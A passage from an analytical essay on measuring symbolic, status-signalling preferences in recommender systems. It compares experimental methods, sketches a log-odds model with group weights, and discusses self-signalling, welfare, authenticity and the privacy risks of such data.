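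An experiment on a few hundred people may not show what would happen if everyone's scores became public, because people judge a score against what others achieve. Suppose having a score made public is worth 30 cents to a person for every 100 points above the average, and minus 30 cents for every 100 points below it. For three people who score 600, 800 and 1,000, the values are −60, 0 and +60 cents, which add up to zero. If recognition spurs them all to score 100 points more, the average also rises by 100 and the values stay the same. The charity is better off, but the participants have worked harder for the same pride and shame. If the value rises more slowly at high scores, as it did for the online workers, shame tends to outweigh pride.

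Researchers could adapt the method to goods by asking what people would pay to have a purchase displayed. If Ines would pay $1 to show her friends the red cap but would have to be paid $3 to show them the blue one, the red cap's symbolic advantage over the blue one is worth $4 to her. The subtraction removes any general dislike of attention, which affects both caps equally. Offering to pay for attention may itself be embarrassing, especially with a cap, because the buyer can't say, as a donor could, that she wants to set an example.

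### Adoption records, reasons and observers

Platforms hold records of who acquired an item and when, which could show how theatre students responded each time rowers bought something the theatre students owned. But the two groups' behaviour may be related for other reasons, such as a rowing competition that leads rowers to buy caps in the same week that exams keep theatre students indoors. The platform's recommendations can also distort the record. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites an argument that algorithmic systems reshape the behaviour they are meant to measure. If a few rowers buy red caps and a shop's recommender starts showing the caps to rowers instead of theatre students, sales will shift from one group to the other even if neither cares what the other wears.

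Asking people why they chose something avoids this confusion, but people may not know their motives or may not want to admit them. When asked for their preferences, they may also misrepresent them to get better recommendations, much as some Douyin users skip videos they like (*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, 2022). Stated reasons are probably more useful for suggesting which items to test than for measuring how strong a motive is.

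Observers have less reason to mislead than people defending their own tastes. Berger and Heath's raters and the participants in Larsen and Jæger's Danish experiment were judging hypothetical people. A shop could ask a sample of students who they think wears red caps and repeat the question every few months. Their answers would estimate *P*(*g* | *x*), the term for an observer's belief in the symbolic value formula, but would not show whether Ines wants observers to hold that belief.

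| Method | What it identifies | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random visibility | How much a given audience changes a choice | Thousands of choosers, or hundreds who choose twice | Choosers overlook the setting, or use the item in public anyway |
| Pricing recognition | The money value of being seen with each option | Real payments and a long questionnaire | People conceal that they want attention |
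| Dated adoption records | How one group responds when another takes up an item | Little money for a platform, but a large loss of privacy | An outside event or the recommender moves both groups |
| Asking for reasons | Motives that people know about and will admit | Low | People misjudge or misreport their motives |
| Asking observers | What a choice conveys to a given audience | A panel that answers again as meanings change | The answers omit what the chooser wants to convey |

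Randomising whether others can see a choice works well in combination with observers' ratings of that choice. The ratings estimate what the choice conveys, and the change in behaviour when others can see it shows whether the chooser wants to convey that.

### A training record and a model to use it

An ordinary purchase log has a user, an item and a date. To fit the symbolic term, a developer would need a record more like this one:

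| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Chooser | A code that stands for Ines |
| Options offered | Red cap, blue cap |
| Choice | Red cap |
| Visibility, assigned at random | Others will see it |
| Audience | Students at her college |
| Date | 3 March |
| Audience's beliefs about red caps on that date | 90% theatre students, 10% rowers |
| Audience's beliefs about blue caps on that date | 10% theatre students, 90% rowers |

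The model can then be a modest extension of an ordinary recommender. If *v* is 1 when others will see the choice and 0 when they won't, the log-odds that user *u* picks A over B are

$$f_u(A) - f_u(B) + v\sum_g w_{ug}\,[P_a(g \mid A) - P_a(g \mid B)]$$

The functional values *f* can come from the usual user and item vectors. *P* comes from the observers' ratings and now depends on the audience *a*. Training has to estimate the weights *w*, which represent how much the user wants this audience to see her as a member of each group. Private choices affect only *f*, while public choices affect both *f* and *w*.

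Ines's weights were 2 for theatre students and −2 for rowers. If she finds the caps equally comfortable, the formula gives a 0.5 probability that she picks the red cap in private and 0.96 in public. After the 400 extra rowers buy red caps and observers notice, the red cap's public lead falls from 3.2 to 1.6 and the probability to 0.83. The developer needs only new observer ratings to make this prediction, so the model can adjust before Ines changes her behaviour.

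When observers consider only two groups, their beliefs about each cap add up to 100%, so only the difference between Ines's two weights affects her choice. Weights of 4 and 0 predict the same choices between red and blue as weights of 2 and −2. These choices therefore can't show whether she wants to look like a theatre student or just wants to avoid looking like a rower. Offering her a plain cap that observers associate with neither group would show which it is. If the plain cap is as comfortable as the red one, weights of 2 and −2 imply that she picks red over plain 83% of the time in public, and weights of 4 and 0 imply 97%.

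Testing such a model on a random sample of held-back choices would reveal little, because a model can predict those choices well without separating symbolic value from the rest of an item's value. A harder test would train the model on only the public choices for some items, then measure how well it predicts private choices of those items. If the model has learned Ines's weights from other products and observers have rated the cap, it can calculate the cap's symbolic value and subtract it from the total to predict her private choice. A developer whose model passed this test would not have to run a visibility experiment for every item in the shop.

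Individual weights will be hard to estimate, just as the personal adjustments were in Eldagla and colleagues' reward model. A developer should probably start with an average weight for each of a few groups, and move a user's weights away from the group average only after repeated evidence.

### Signalling to oneself

The most serious objection to all this is that even a private choice may be symbolic. Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec proposed that people are often unsure of their own character and infer it from what they do, much as an observer would. In their model, a choice brings outcome utility, which comes from its consequences, and diagnostic utility, which is the pleasure or pain of what it reveals about the chooser. *A Response to Prelec* discusses a person who has quit smoking and is considering one cigarette. The outcome utility is positive because a single cigarette is pleasant and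 does little harm, but the diagnostic utility is negative because smoking it suggests that he is still a smoker.

Diagnostic utility adds a third term, *d*, to the two-term utility. Private choices then measure *f* + *d* instead of *f*, so a model that treats them as purely functional will be wrong about some items. It might recommend cigarettes less often than their taste would justify, or recommend too many of the serious novels that a reader buys to feel well read.

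Subtracting private from public log-odds still removes *d* if *d* is the same in both conditions. The difference is the part of an item's value that depends on other people seeing it, which a service needs when a choice moves from private to public. But *d* could differ between the conditions, because being watched might make people examine themselves more closely or distract them from doing so.

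Researchers can also measure some of *d* by keeping choices private and varying what those choices imply about the chooser. Schneider's experiment with products that extremists favoured came close to this, but self-image may not be the only reason participants were willing to pay less for the products. Some may have been disgusted by the association or not wanted to support a company that extremists like.

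These experiments can't explain the origin of a taste that began as a mark of class. If someone's upbringing taught her to love Bach, as Bourdieu described, and she loves it just as much alone, the experiments would find no symbolic motive, and by the definitions used here she has none. Explaining where her taste came from would take decades of data on people who moved between classes. A sociologist would need that explanation, but a service could recommend music to her without it.

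### Preference, choice and welfare

Even if a shop has measured a customer's symbolic preferences accurately, whether it should act on them depends on why satisfying preferences is good. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue that researchers who study recommenders have no coherent answer. These researchers usually justify recommenders by claiming that the systems estimate what users prefer and that giving people what they prefer makes them better off. Khosrowi and Beck object that the field lacks a clear account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and relies on economic theories that behavioural science and philosophy have since undermined.

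Bernheim and Rangel, in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a cautious way to infer welfare from inconsistent choices. Roughly, jacket A counts as better than jacket B for someone only if she never chooses B when A is available. If she always chooses A in public and B in private, this test can't rank the jackets, because she chooses each when the other is available. An analyst could instead treat "A in public" and "A in private" as different options, since being seen in a jacket is part of what she gets. Her choices are then consistent, and she is better off with A in public and B in private.

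But the second approach assumes that someone who pays to make a good impression is glad to have the chance. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, point out that inferring welfare from choice is problematic when the act of choosing itself causes guilt, pride or anxiety. For example, a man who gives $20 because a colleague is holding out a collection tin prefers giving to refusing, but he might have taken another corridor if he had seen the tin in time. Similarly, recognition made the Boston students work harder, though most of them would have paid to keep their scores hidden.

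The case for serving symbolic preferences is that people have good reasons to care what others think of them. A job applicant wants a suit that interviewers will take seriously, a widow may want to wear black, and a new arrival in a city may want people who share her faith to recognise her. A recommender that ignored these wishes would not help people do what they were trying to do. It would also replace their view of what clothes are for with the developer's, which is no more neutral than serving their wishes.

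Serving symbolic preferences for everyone causes harms that individual customers don't take into account. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* describes social welfare functions, which combine the preferences of everyone affected into one number. Suppose that 100 new customers each gain 1 unit of welfare from a platinum card, and 300 existing owners each lose 0.5 because the card has become less exclusive. Total welfare falls by 50, even though every new customer is pleased. The paper stresses that every such calculation involves value judgements, since somebody has to decide whose preferences to count, as a bank does when it counts only its new customers.

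This argument applies much more strongly to rank than to belonging. One person can move up a ranking only if someone else moves down, but a widow who wears black takes nothing from other widows. A model that estimated a weight for each group could at least help a designer tell these cases apart, which a single score for popularity or prestige could not.

### Wanting to want it

A philosopher might object that helping people manage impressions makes them less authentic. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2025) gives an account of authenticity that fits symbolic preferences well. It draws on Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, which are for things, and second-order desires, which are about which desires to have. Brown's example is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and wishes she had become a painter. She wants to be a lawyer enough to go to work every day,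 but she doesn't endorse that desire.

By this standard, a symbolic preference is inauthentic only if the person would disown it. Ines may be happy that she wants to look like a theatre student, while a classmate buys the same cap and despises himself for caring. Their purchases and even their weights *w* could be identical, so the experiments described above would not distinguish them. Brown also mentions a stricter idea of authenticity, modelled on children who don't wonder what others will think of their clothes. That idea would make every symbolic preference suspect, but Brown's argument doesn't depend on it.

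Brown argues that recommenders frustrate second-order desires because they rely on uninformative behavioural signals. Brown reproduces a simplified formula for ranking posts that gives a predicted like a weight of 1, a comment 3 and a share 10. A 5% chance that a user shares a post therefore counts as much as a 50% chance that she likes it. Sharing is usually the most public of these actions, so the formula gives the most weight to the behaviour most open to symbolic motives, without any check on whether users endorse those motives.

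Recommendations can also help people understand themselves. A shopper who keeps seeing expensive watches may ask whether she really cares that much about status. But she may draw the wrong conclusion if the shop showed her the watches because of their profit margin. Brown therefore wants recommenders that users can control and that explain their suggestions. For symbolic preferences, a shop could let customers say whether they are buying for themselves or for an occasion, and label a suggestion "popular with people at your college" when that is the reason for it. Customers could then decide which desires to follow, since only they know which ones they endorse.

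### A record of what people hide

The model would also need sensitive data. Bonicalzi et al., in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, list privacy breaches and the sale of personal information to third parties among the concerns about recommenders that track their users. Inferring users' group and status increases these risks. Ordinary purchases already reveal much about income and politics, and a developer who wanted to know how theatre students react to rowers would have a reason to label every customer by group.

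The weights could be more revealing than the labels, because a large gap between someone's private and public choices shows what he likes but hides. Suppose a man listens to gospel music alone every day but never plays it when his colleagues can see. His listening log shows that he likes gospel, but the gap also shows that he doesn't want his colleagues to know. An employer or a blackmailer would learn more from the gap than from the log. Advertisers could also use the gap, by reminding a customer of the group he is afraid of being taken for a member of.

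Some study designs reveal less about the people in them. An experiment can start with choices that are already public and hide a random share of them, so nobody loses privacy by taking part. Asking volunteers to let their private choices be revealed would be riskier, and would probably underestimate symbolic motives, because the people with most to hide would refuse. Observers can rate what a cap conveys without anyone recording who owns one. A developer can estimate average weights for a large population and delete the individual choices, though the model would then treat a proud theatre student and a reluctant one alike.

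If customers described their audience, the shop would have much less to infer. If Ines says she wants a cap that will help her fit in among theatre students, the shop can combine her request with observers' ratings and suggest the red one. It doesn't need to know what she studies, what her friends have bought or what she listens to alone. She would gain little by lying about her reasons, because the shop would then recommend a cap for an occasion she doesn't have.
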